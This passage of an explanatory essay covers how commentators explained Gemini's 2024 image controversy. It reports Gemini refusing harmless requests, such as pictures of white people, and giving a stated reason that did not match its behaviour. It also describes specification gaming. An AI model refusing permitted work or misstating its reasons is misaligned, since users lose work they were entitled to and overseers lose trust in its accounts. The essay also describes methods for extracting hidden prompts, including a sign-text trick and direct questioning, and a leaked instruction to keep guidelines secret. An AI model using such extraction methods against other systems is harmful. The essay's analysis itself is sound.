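# How AI safety and rationalist commentators explained the 2024 Gemini image controversy

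## What Gemini drew in February 2024 and how it happened

For three weeks in February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew pictures of people on request. Many of the historical pictures showed people of the wrong race or sex, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniform, Native American or Black Founding Fathers of the United States, and a woman as pope. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people. Google apologised, switched off all pictures of people, and began restoring the feature six months later.

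The pictures harmed hardly anyone but Google, but the argument about them continued long after Gemini stopped producing them because people disagreed about what had gone wrong. The capture explanation was that the pictures reflected the politics of the staff who had shaped the product. The control-failure explanation was that Google had wanted something reasonable but could not get its model to do it. The second explanation attracted people with no special interest in Google or in American arguments about race, because they study how to get models to do what their makers intend.

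These commentators use the term "AI alignment" for the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity intend. The Dispatch, a conservative American magazine, divided alignment into a technical question (how to make a model hold to a set of values at all) and a political one (whose values those should be), both of which the Gemini controversy raised.

AI ethics is a different field from AI safety and studies the harms AI does at present, such as bias, stereotyping and exclusion. The wish to stop image generators from drawing every chief executive as a white man comes from AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell is one of the field's best-known figures. She once co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had since become chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face.

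The AI safety community consists of researchers and writers concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. It overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the web forum LessWrong and related blogs. Some people whose verdicts on Gemini spread widely belonged to neither community. Yishan Wong, whose posts did much to popularise the control-failure explanation, was a former chief executive of Reddit who ran a reforestation company.

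### From launch to pause and back

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature was free and worked in English in most countries, according to Google's *Bard’s latest updates*. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024).

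Complaints grew quickly on 20 and 21 February. The author of the post that first drew attention to the issue had asked for images of Australian, American, British and German women, rather than historical figures, and all four requests produced women with darker skin, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation*. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, pointed out that such women exist.

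The historical pictures were harder to defend. An X account that campaigns against "wokeness" posted Gemini's answer to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes the four men in it: a Native American in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial dress. The same account also got pictures of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as a pope. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced similar results from other users, who had asked for a medieval British king and "a 1943 German Soldier". One user quoted in Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less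 accurate. Another had tried, as a game, to get Gemini to draw a Caucasian man and had not yet succeeded.

Nobody measured how often this happened, and people post the worst pictures they get. When a Washington Post reporter tried the feature before Google closed it, six everyday requests, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, all produced white people.

On Wednesday 21 February Google said that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Krawczyk said Gemini would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical requests had "more nuance to them". He called the planned fix "part of the alignment process", apparently meaning ordinary adjustment after complaints. By then Elon Musk, the owner of X and of a competing AI company, had joined the criticism. On Thursday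 morning, with one of the images on the front page of the New York Post, Google paused the generation of all images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published Google's explanation on 23 February. On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo, which Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed in full. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. The memo covered text as well as images, because users had by then moved on to the chatbot's written answers about politics.

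During the pause, Brown (2024) tried Gemini for the libertarian magazine Reason and reported the results in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*. When asked for the pope, Gemini produced a picture of Pope Francis. When asked for a Black Viking, it replied that Google was working on images of people, and when asked for "a white lady", it listed the ingredients of a cocktail.

Images of people came back in stages. On 28 August 2024 Google's *New in Gemini* announced a new image generator, Imagen 3, and said that paying subscribers would soon be able to generate pictures of people with it, at first only in English. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. In October it gave Imagen 3 to all users but kept pictures of people for subscribers, as PhoneArena's *All Gemini users around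 the world get access to Imagen 3* (2024) reported. Free accounts in the United States began to get them in February 2025, according to the technology writer Tess Ryan. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found the feature on only some of the accounts he checked. Free users had therefore waited about a year. Google has since switched to an image model from the Gemini family itself, which The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users* (2026) describes.

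### From the request to the picture

In February 2024, the Gemini chatbot was a language model that produced text and passed it to a separate program, Imagen 2, which made the pictures. Imagen 2 was a diffusion model, which means it started with random visual noise and removed the noise in small steps, guided by a written description, until an image remained.

Through prompt rewriting, the chatbot turned the user's request into a new, usually longer description and sent that to Imagen 2. The user saw the picture but normally not the description. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) took its title from this arrangement, comparing Gemini to a manager who adds his own reading to every request before handing it down.

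Prompt rewriting has an innocent use, because short requests leave nearly everything open and the language model fills the gaps. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 to "generate a banana", the language model wrote a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana with smooth, glossy skin on a white background. Rewriting is also the most convenient place for a company to influence the pictures in other ways. The company can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It can also train the finished model further, which is called fine-tuning, so that it habitually rewrites prompts in a certain way.

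A comparison with ImageFX suggests that Gemini's trouble arose at this stage. Google released ImageFX, an experimental tool that lets users prompt the image generator without a chatbot in between, on the same day it added image generation to Bard. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* states that both ran on Imagen 2. Tom's Guide asked ImageFX for people from medieval England and got historically plausible English people. One journalist ran this test with a few prompts and gave no count of results, and ImageFX may have had filters of its own. Still, if Imagen 2 had learned to draw medieval England as multiracial, the fault should have appeared in both products.

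Mitchell gave The Washington Post two possible explanations of what Google had added around the generator. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have left the requests alone and generated ten pictures, used software to estimate the skin tone of the people in them, and shown the four that ranked highest. Either method would explain Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers, and ImageFX would not have used it.

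The evidence favours the explanation that words were added to users' prompts. Within days, people were circulating an instruction that supposedly came from inside Gemini. The version The Dispatch printed told the model, for any picture with people in it, to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so", to represent all groups equally, and not to reveal the guidelines. The "I" is odd because the text is written as if by the user, who had written none of it.

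The magazine did not explain how anyone had obtained this wording. One known method was to ask Gemini. According to The Daily Wire's *Just when you think the Google Gemini AI story can't get any*, an engineer named Alex Younger requested a portrait of leprechauns and then asked whether anything had been added to his prompt without his knowledge. After some prodding, he got a reply stating that Gemini had added words such as "diverse" or "inclusive", or had specified ethnicities and genders. The Daily Wire is partisan and hostile to Google, but the method is familiar, and anyone could try it while the feature was running.

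The other method, which was older, was to request a sign and leave its text unfinished. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL-E 2 the request "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". OpenAI's software had added these words to the end of the request, so the generator drew them as the sign's text. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got the same effect with "a person holding a sign that says", which produced a picture of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to a New Scientist report preserved in the AI Incident Database. In February 2024 users reported that the method worked on Gemini too. A request for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" reportedly produced a sign with the words "black african".

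A chatbot's description of its own instructions is poor evidence by itself, because a language model will give a plausible answer whether or not it has the true one. The sign is better evidence, because the hidden words appeared in a generated picture without anyone asking the chatbot to describe itself. It also counts against Mitchell's second possibility, because sorting finished pictures by skin tone would not write an ethnicity on a sign. Ars Technica judged the extracted description consistent with how system prompts generally work, but Google did not confirm the instructions. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, wrote that nobody knew for certain whether Gemini rewrote prompts this way, though the pictures gave strong hints. On LessWrong, *The Gemini Incident Continues* discussed the leaked text under the proviso "if this is true". It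 is reasonable to be confident that Gemini added words for ethnicity and sex, but much less confident about the exact sentence that made it do so.

Solana gave a more elaborate account in March in *Google's Culture of Fear*, relying on unnamed Google employees. He is a technology commentator from outside the safety community, and his article is openly contemptuous of the company's diversity policies. He reported that the chatbot passed image requests to a second, smaller language model used only to rewrite them. In his account, Google had fine-tuned this model on examples from a third model, which followed a "preamble" on diversity several pages long. The second model might turn a request for an auto mechanic into one for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image generator would then check the text, draw the pictures and check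 those too. A preamble of several pages does not match the few sentences that users extracted, so at least one of the two accounts is incomplete. In both accounts, software rewrote the request to add diversity before Imagen 2 received it.

### Why companies correct for diversity

Companies train image generators on huge collections of pictures and captions from the web, mostly from the United States and Europe. When prompted for a type of person, a generator tends to draw the most common version of that type repeatedly rather than reproduce the mix in its training data. Phan cites a study in which DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". Generators can also overrepresent non-white people. When The Washington Post prompted another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, for a person receiving social services, it showed only non-white people, although 63% of food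 stamp recipients in the United States were white.

Mitchell recommended assembling better training data, which is the thorough remedy but is slow and expensive. Rewriting the request costs almost nothing, and OpenAI had adopted that approach in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, "like 'firefighter'", and reported that users became twelve times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not mention that the technique worked by adding words to the prompt. After Baio's signs had made this clear, Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user."

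Google also had a commercial reason to vary the people in Gemini's images. It has users all over the world, and Gemini usually did not know who was asking or whom they expected to see. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* argued that offering several kinds of people makes it more likely that the user will like one of them on the first try.

By October 2023 OpenAI had a more careful version of prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a technical report released with the product, states that the generator by default drew people who looked white, female and young. ChatGPT therefore rewrote requests to describe more varied people, but only where the request was "ungrounded", meaning too vague to determine how the people should look. The report warns that rewriting can change the meaning of a request, which was the method's main hazard and the one Gemini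 ran into four months later. Early versions had sometimes put people into scenes that should have had none. OpenAI also compared several set-ups on an internal test of how well the rewriting matched its aims. The plain system scored 60.8, a tuned system prompt raised that to 64.0, and a second round of rewriting by a fine-tuned model raised it to 77.1. The company launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience.

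DALL-E 3's weaker correction did not always apply. When Baum and Villasenor tested it in the spring of 2024, the language model added "a diverse group" to the description when the prompt was "a group of rich people", but not when it was "rich people". All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The one rewritten description they print for that prompt, which they call typical, doesn't mention race, sex or age. When the description leaves these traits out, the image generator reverts to its defaults. A company worried about this result has a reason to make its rule broader, and a broad rule seems to have caused Google's failure.

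Suppose an image generator would draw a white man nine times in ten when asked for "a doctor". A rule that adds an ethnicity and a sex to each person when the user hasn't specified them turns the request into "a South Asian woman who is a doctor", "a Black man who is a doctor" and so on, and the user gets a believable range of doctors. The same rule also adds an ethnicity to "a 1943 German soldier". Even with every part of the system working as designed, Imagen 2 receives a request for a Black or Asian soldier in the German army of 1943 and draws one.

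The reported instruction applies only "if I forgot to do so". This is the wrong condition because it depends on whether the user named an ethnicity, even though the year and the nationality have already settled the question. OpenAI's 2022 rule, read literally, had the same defect, though in practice its software added words to only some prompts.

*The Gemini Incident Continues* sketches a better rule, in which the software first asks the language model how often one would expect to see a woman, a Black person or an Asian person in the requested situation. For the doctor the answer is "often", and the software adds the terms at roughly those rates. For the soldier the answer is "almost never", and the software sends the request to Imagen 2 unchanged. The language model would usually answer correctly because it was trained on a great deal of historical text. The rule requires one more query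 for each picture. Proponents of the two main explanations disagree about whether such a fix would have worked in general.

### What Google admitted and what it left out

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two faults. The first was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The German soldier is such a case. The second was that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. *The Gemini Incident Continues* gives an example of the second fault. Gemini refused to draw a white drill rapper, on the grounds that the music had its roots in particular communities, but drew a female drill rapper holding a pistol.

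Raghavan wrote that someone who asked Gemini for football players should probably get a mixture of people, and someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group or to produce historically inaccurate pictures.

The instruction that users extracted cannot explain both faults. A rule for adding an ethnicity when the user has named none gives no reason to refuse when the user has named one. Something else caused the refusals, and Raghavan's post is vague about what it was. He wrote that the model grew more cautious "over time", but a finished model changes only if someone retrains it or edits its instructions or filters. He did not say whether this happened before the launch or during the three weeks after it.

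*Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, an article on the website of the Florida television station WSVN, called the post a "partial explanation", which seems fair. *The Gemini Incident Continues* was harsher. It accepted that the stated intentions were good but called the explanation of what went wrong "highly disingenuous", chiefly because Raghavan never said how Google could have failed to notice the problem. It added that if the concern was serving a worldwide audience, Gemini had access to its users' locations but didn't use them.

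Solana reported that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. His sources were anonymous and he was not a neutral reporter, so this remains an allegation. It is an important one, because knowingly shipping a fault is a different kind of mistake from being surprised by it. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. In his memo, Pichai listed better procedures for the future but did not say which of the old ones had failed. Neither he nor Raghavan said who had written the rule, or whether anyone at Google had asked Gemini for a historical figure before 1 February.

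## The explanation that Google's staff built in their politics

The capture explanation starts from the fact that someone chose to write Gemini's rule about ethnicity. In its strongest form, the explanation is that some staff held firm views about whom pictures ought to show and wrote those views into the product, while colleagues who might have objected either agreed or kept quiet. Nobody at Google need have wanted a picture of a Black Nazi. On this account, the German soldiers were an embarrassing by-product of a preference that ran through the whole chatbot. The word "capture", which the conservative activist Christopher Rufo also used, fits because the claim is that a faction had taken over decisions that belonged to the company.

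### Who made the case

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidity. He thought the most generous explanation for the pictures was that the company feared bad press. Within a week he changed his mind, after users began posting Gemini's written answers on political subjects. He decided that a timid company would not volunteer opinions like those.

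Thompson now blamed Google's culture, which he compared to Microsoft's. When Microsoft finished Windows Phone 7, employees paraded through its campus with a mock hearse for the iPhone, which was by then far ahead of them. Thompson argued that years of monopoly in Windows had kept them from learning that their assumptions were wrong. Google's monopoly in search, he argued, had protected a belief that the company had "the obligation to tell users what they ought to believe". He didn't suppose that most managers were zealots. The nicest assumption, he wrote, was that they wanted to build products without being yelled at, and so had let the activists run the company. He wanted Google to remove both the activists and the people who had indulged them, up to and including Pichai.

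Nate Silver, the election forecaster, made a narrower claim. On 23 February, the day Google published its explanation, he wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He called a request for Vikings or ice hockey players "the base case, not an edge case", so what needed explaining was how a company of Google's size had approved the product. This claim concerns what Google could have foreseen and doesn't explain why anyone gave the instruction. Silver and Thompson were both outside observers with no access to the system.

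Two well-known investors agreed. Reason (2024) quotes Paul Graham, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, calling the pictures "a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture", and Marc Andreessen describing "deliberate bias" in many commercial AI systems. The magazine adds that neither man was an AI "doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

The view also had supporters closer to the safety community, among readers of Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who writes mostly about AI and thinks it could kill everyone. One commenter on his LessWrong posts thought Google had introduced the bias on purpose but probably hadn't meant it to be so strong. Another, on Substack, argued that Google had hired many people for "responsible AI", who had spelled out the biases they wanted, and that those biases had appeared, so haggling over exact shares of blame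 was "undignified". A third suggested that Google was advertising its loyalty to progressives so that they would target another company, though he thought his own theory improbable. A fourth called the pictures perfect alignment because the model had done what its makers told it to do.

Brian Chau made the most detailed accusation, in From the New World's *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism*. He campaigned against AI safety regulation, running the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit formed to "oppose the escalating panic around AI", and writing for Reason against a "doomsday-driven" AI bill in California. His Gemini article ends with an appeal for donations to the Alliance. A finding that federal AI policy had produced an anti-white chatbot would have been very useful to him. That doesn't make it false, and anyone can check it against the public Google document he relied on.

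### The evidence for intent

Anyone who read the rule could have predicted the failure. Mowshowitz did not hold the view that Google's staff built in their politics, but he counted this predictability as a strong point in its favour.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a more mundane explanation. He told a gathering in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because of "not thorough testing", as Fortune (2024) reported. But Google had tested Gemini a good deal. According to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations to Gemini Advanced, the version built on Google's largest model, and tens of thousands of staff tried it within 14 hours of getting access. Google's description of these trials mentions safety, tone and neutrality on sensitive topics, but not pictures of people. Perhaps nobody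 asked for a picture of a medieval king, or somebody did and Google launched the feature anyway. Unnamed employees told Solana that the team had received warnings before the launch, which supports the second possibility. If they are right, thin testing was not the main cause. Almost everyone he interviewed also used the phrase "culture of fear", which might explain why nobody pursued the warnings.

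The unequal refusals are better evidence. When Thompson asked for a picture of a white man, Gemini replied that it was "unable to fulfill your request as it specifies a particular ethnicity", according to BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* (2024). That reason would apply equally to a request for a Black man. But users found that Gemini refused to draw groups specified as white and drew groups specified as other races, as the columnist Ross Douthat recounted in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024). The stated reason was therefore not the real one. A clumsy rule for showing a range of people would not produce this difference either, so something in Gemini was treating the word "white" itself as a reason to refuse.

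Gemini could have learned to refuse requests for images of white people without anyone deciding that it should. According to Google's technical report, staff and language models wrote sample queries in about 20 categories of harm, including hate speech. A language model then revised the answers to fit Google's content policy, and Gemini trained on the results. Suppose the hate speech samples included many requests for all-white groups, because racists make such requests, and hardly any for all-Black groups. Gemini would then learn to refuse the first kind and grant the second. This is a guess at the mechanism, but it uses only steps that Google described. If it is right, the refusals reflected somebody's assumptions, not a policy. Platformer, judging by Google's first public response, also took the refusals for "a bug rather than a policy choice".

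### The written answers

Thompson and Douthat relied mainly on Gemini's text responses. Douthat reported that it refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, but said cannibalism was not a clear-cut issue. Thompson reported that it refused to promote meat or write a brief in favour of fossil fuels, and that it described effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, as a violent ideology. Silver described the general tendency as "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

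The useful examples are pairs of similar requests that Gemini treated differently, since a single odd answer proves little. Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. Another user found that it would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God. Block and Reingold (2024) report in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that when asked whether Elon Musk or Hitler was more dangerous, Gemini called the matter complex, but it called the same question about Barack Obama "inappropriate and misleading".

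Many of these pairs weren't stable, which makes them weaker evidence. Mowshowitz repeated some of the tests and found that Gemini might refuse a request once and grant it the next time. It had refused to write someone a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos, but it wrote one for Mowshowitz. When he repeated Carney's request for the case for large families, Gemini gave a feeble argument instead of refusing, though Google could have patched it by then. He had also seen an attempt to measure Gemini's politics numerically, and the results were much milder than Silver's description. He presumed at first that the worst cases were exceptional, but worried that such measurements would miss bias on particular subjects.

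Some of the most ridiculed answers had no political direction. When Mowshowitz asked whether it was right or wrong to tell the truth, Gemini answered that this was a complex question. Ajit Pai, the Republican who had repealed the net neutrality rules as head of the Federal Communications Commission, asked Gemini to compare him with Hitler and got an equivocal answer. He then got equally equivocal answers about the commission's other heads. Thompson had listed the comparison between Hitler and the repeal of net neutrality among his examples of a consistent viewpoint, but Pai's result suggests that Gemini was trained to avoid verdicts of any kind. The pairs about children and rights are harder to explain this way.

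According to its technical report, Google trained the model not to take sides in controversial conversations, such as those about elections, and separately tested its neutrality. Lopsided answers therefore broke Google's written rules. Someone who holds the capture view can reply that people with uniform politics will write a lopsided answer and think it neutral. This is plausible, and probably the best version of the argument about text. Brin said that Google hadn't "fully understood" the leftward lean and that "that's not our intention". A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, told Block and Reingold that the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it", which could be true even if Google didn't intend the lean.

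### The staff and their views

Once the pictures had spread, X users searched the old posts of Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, and found several about white people and racism. BGR said they might explain Gemini's behaviour. According to Reason, Krawczyk deleted them. The posts are weak evidence, because they show what one manager believed, not what he told anyone to build.

Krawczyk's statement during the controversy is more informative. He wrote that Google designed image generation to "reflect our global user base" and took "representation and bias seriously", as VentureBeat reported. The technical report describes Google's guidelines for reducing bias in nearly the same words. Google had thus deliberately and openly adopted a policy of showing varied people. The capture explanation is right about this, and hardly anyone disputes it. Commentators disagree about whether the rest followed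 from political conviction.

Most of the detail in the culture argument came from former and current employees. One person close to Gemini's safety work told Solana that "probably half" of its engineering hours went into diversity. His sources said that a group called Responsible AI championed the system, while the separate Trust and Safety group was more pragmatic. Block and Reingold's interviewees said that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of tiny software fixes. The two reporters also noted that Google employees gave 88% of their political donations in 2020 to Democrats.

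Their most prominent source, Shaun Maguire, was a partner in Google's venture capital arm until 2019, well before Gemini existed. He complained mainly about hiring and promotion, and the venture arm called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". Testimony like his makes it plausible that an employee who disliked the diversity rule would have stayed silent, but it can't show that one did.

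### Chau's reading of the technical report

Chau claimed to have documentary proof. He described fine-tuning as the stage at which Google gave its model an ideology by updating it with datasets of predetermined answers. That is a hostile but fair summary of one step, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. In describing the next step, he wrongly expanded "RM" as "Reinforcement Mechanism". The report defines it as a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to score answers.

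Chau's "smoking gun" was a section on representational harms, meaning stereotyped or demeaning portrayals of groups. The section names three datasets: Winogender, WinoBias and BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA). He called the datasets extremely ideological and thought they were likely the direct cause of Gemini's refusal to depict white people.

All three datasets are tests. Winogender and WinoBias consist of sentences with a pronoun and an occupation, and check whether a model assumes that "she" must be the nurse. A typical BBQ item describes two people and asks which of them did something, without saying who did. The correct answer is that one can't tell. Another version supplies the missing fact, which then determines the correct answer, even when that answer agrees with the stereotype. Chau's complaint that such datasets put ideology above accuracy therefore misdescribes how they work.

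In its report, Google presents the three as ways to measure the finished model's text answers and does not list them as training data. The rest of the section covers the model's descriptions of images and videos that people show it. None of it concerns image generation, which Imagen 2 did. Google's BBQ result also fits poorly with Chau's theory. Gemini's average was close to zero on a scale from −1, for answers that go against stereotypes, to 1, for answers that reinforce them. A model that Google had trained to contradict stereotypes should have scored well below zero.

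Chau emphasized a passage in which Google's researchers say that models now score close to 99% on most of these datasets and that the field needs new measures of bias. He read the figure as "near total ideological conformity" and the call for new measures as a search for new problems. The 99% is the share of questions the models answered correctly. When every strong model gets nearly everything right, researchers in any branch of AI can no longer use the test to compare models, so they look for a harder one.

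Chau's argument has a little support in the report, which says that Google runs some evaluations during development to improve the model and that these can include outside academic tests. If engineers had two candidate versions and kept the one with the better bias score, the test would have influenced the product. But it would have indirectly influenced answers about nurses and pronouns, which is very different from teaching a chatbot to refuse pictures of white men.

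His claim about President Biden is weaker. Chau wrote that the report directly attributed the composition of "these groups" to Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. He called this the first documented case of a government changing a model's political views, and suggested that it might be unconstitutional. The order appears in the report's account of how Google picked outside organisations to test Gemini. Google wanted expertise in areas named in the order, in voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House, and in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The areas include chemical and biological weapons, cyber-security, a model's ability to copy itself, "representational and distributional harms", and "neutrality and factuality".

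These outside groups designed their own tests and ran them on a December 2023 version that Google had already fine-tuned, though their findings could have affected later versions. Nothing in the passage suggests that the order or anyone in the administration dictated the content of Gemini's answers or images.

The report contains better material for the capture explanation than the parts Chau singled out. It confirms that Google's written policies shaped the training answers, and that one aim of those policies was content reflecting a worldwide public. It shows that staff decided how the model should behave, as they do at every AI company. But it doesn't disclose the sample answers or the wording of the policies, which readers would need to judge their politics.

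### Fear of criticism, and Mitchell's reply

The most common reply to the capture explanation was that nobody could have wanted racially diverse Nazis. Solana's own reporting supports this. His sources said the Gemini team was most ashamed of the images of Black and Asian Nazis, which it considered offensive to people of colour. This rules out the idea that someone ordered the pictures, but it doesn't refute Thompson's argument, because he blamed the culture that produced the rule and never said that anyone had intended every result.

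Phan rejected the political reading and called it paranoid. She said commentators had presented technical flaws as a "woke" conspiracy, and that the real problem was that altering prompts is a brittle fix for skewed data.

Fear of criticism explains more of the pattern than staff politics does. Baum and Villasenor, writing for Brookings, cite a 2023 Bloomberg analysis which found that the world shown in images from the generator Stable Diffusion was "run by White male CEOs". Criticism like this pushed companies to make their generators' images more diverse, and critics later attacked Meta's image generator as well as Google's. If Meta had similar trouble, Google's peculiar culture can't be the whole cause.

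A commenter on LessWrong argued that Google would get complaints whatever Gemini did. Complaints that it spread prejudice or dangerous advice might lead to regulation, while complaints that it was too "woke" would blow over once Google had quietly fixed the fault. Even a company with no political convictions would therefore choose to err towards being too "woke". The same reasoning would explain why Gemini refused the word "white" and declined to judge between Musk and Hitler. It explains the one-sided argument about children less well, because a nervous company would have refused both requests. It also leaves Thompson partly right, since a firm that fears one set of critics far more than another will build a product that leans towards the critics it fears.

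Margaret Mitchell attributed the fear to experience. She wrote in TIME that bias in favour of white people was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare" for Google after what she called the Gorilla Incident, when its photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. She thought the Gemini team had been right to expect that the generator would draw too many white people, and right to correct for it.

Mitchell thought the team had then left out the rest of the work. Good practice in AI ethics starts with listing the ways people will foreseeably use a system, including misuse, and asking what the system should do in each case. Someone who wants a historical scene needs different treatment from someone who wants a varied group or someone trying to cause harm, but Gemini treated them all the same way. In a thread during the controversy, Mitchell outlined a system that would work out what the user wanted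 and supply it, refusing only harmful requests such as deepfakes. Asking for a person of a particular type would not count as harmful.

She guessed that the omission happened because Google gave engineers more power than the people trained to think about how people would use the technology. She had a stake in this explanation, because Google had fired her from the ethics team she founded and many critics were now blaming her whole field for the pictures. Safety writers feared that critics would blame them next. Still, Google didn't need hindsight to expect requests for "historical figures", and her method would have caught the fault before launch if anyone had applied it.

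Mowshowitz thought Mitchell's design was sensible and agreed that incompetence was a large part of the explanation. But he argued that people do such things well only if they intend to. Mitchell's method helps teams that want to honour users' requests, so a team that wants to overrule them won't look for it.

He assumed a mixture of causes rather than settling on either explanation: Google's staff had not fully realised what the system was producing, had not realised how absurd it would look to everyone else, and had worked amid internal politics that made both problems worse. He wrote that the proportions might never become known, and that none of the possible mixtures was comforting. Solana, who had sources inside the company and wanted to find a culprit, reported that nobody he spoke to could name a person responsible.

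## The explanation that Google could not control its model

Yishan Wong brought the control-failure explanation to a wide audience on 23 February 2024, the day Google published its own account. He wrote on X that the trouble was "not really about woke/DEI", and he thought people obsessed with that question had missed a much bigger problem. Benzinga reproduced his posts in *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says*.

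Wong explained the problem through Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, which roughly say that they must not harm people, must do as people tell them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. When a robot does something alarming, its users panic and suspect that it wants to kill them, but it turns out to have been following its laws in an unforeseen situation. In the later novels, the robots work out a "Zeroth Law" of their own and conclude, in Wong's summary, that they should irradiate the Earth so that people leave to colonise the galaxy. Wong allowed that Google may have had reasonable aims for Gemini's guardrails, the instructions and filters that restrict a model, but thought the rules had produced results that nobody predicted.

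Mowshowitz took up the thread and added to it. Neither man set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Google did not want Gemini to draw Black and Asian Nazis, or to refuse harmless requests for pictures of white people.
2. Google had the money, the engineers and the motive to prevent both.
3. Gemini did both anyway, in response to simple requests.
4. So Google could not reliably make its model do what it meant.
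5. Companies will build far more capable models with similar methods and under similar pressure, and mistakes with those models could be catastrophic.
6. So people should expect failures of this kind when much more is at stake.

Mowshowitz argued hardest for the third step. He wrote that Google had released a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) "while obviously misaligned". Nobody had needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions, to expose the fault. The fourth step is the weak point, because a company can fail to do something it was able to do.

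### Literal rules and missing common sense

Two writers from outside the AI safety community offered reasons to think that control really was difficult. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?*, Alberto Romero classed the pictures as specification gaming, which Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A standard example is a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

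Romero thought Gemini had treated Google's wish for diversity in the same way, since nobody at Google could have wanted pictures of Black British kings. He grouped the pictures with a chess robot that broke a finger and a car on autopilot that hit a truck it had not detected. He concluded that AI companies try to steer their models but "don't know how to do it well". He also wrote that the problem has no solution, but gave no argument for that.

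Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called Gemini "just lousy software" in *Has Google gone too woke?*. He approved of Google's attempt to correct for bias but thought it required an understanding that no current system had. In his view, a sensible system would draw different people for "CEOs from the 1950s" and "CEOs from the present". It would distinguish a request for the crew of Apollo 11, which has one right answer, from a request for present-day astronauts, which has many, and it would ask when it was unsure. He argued that models had grown enormously without a matching improvement in their common sense about history and culture. GZERO Media similarly concluded that language models struggle with historical accuracy.

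Romero described a model that did not follow its developers' intentions, whereas Marcus described one that could not infer them.

### Four faults that the argument runs together

A badly written instruction is the best-supported explanation, since both the wording users extracted and the words on the signs point to one. A human illustrator given only the finished description, "an Asian German soldier in 1943", would have drawn what Imagen 2 drew.

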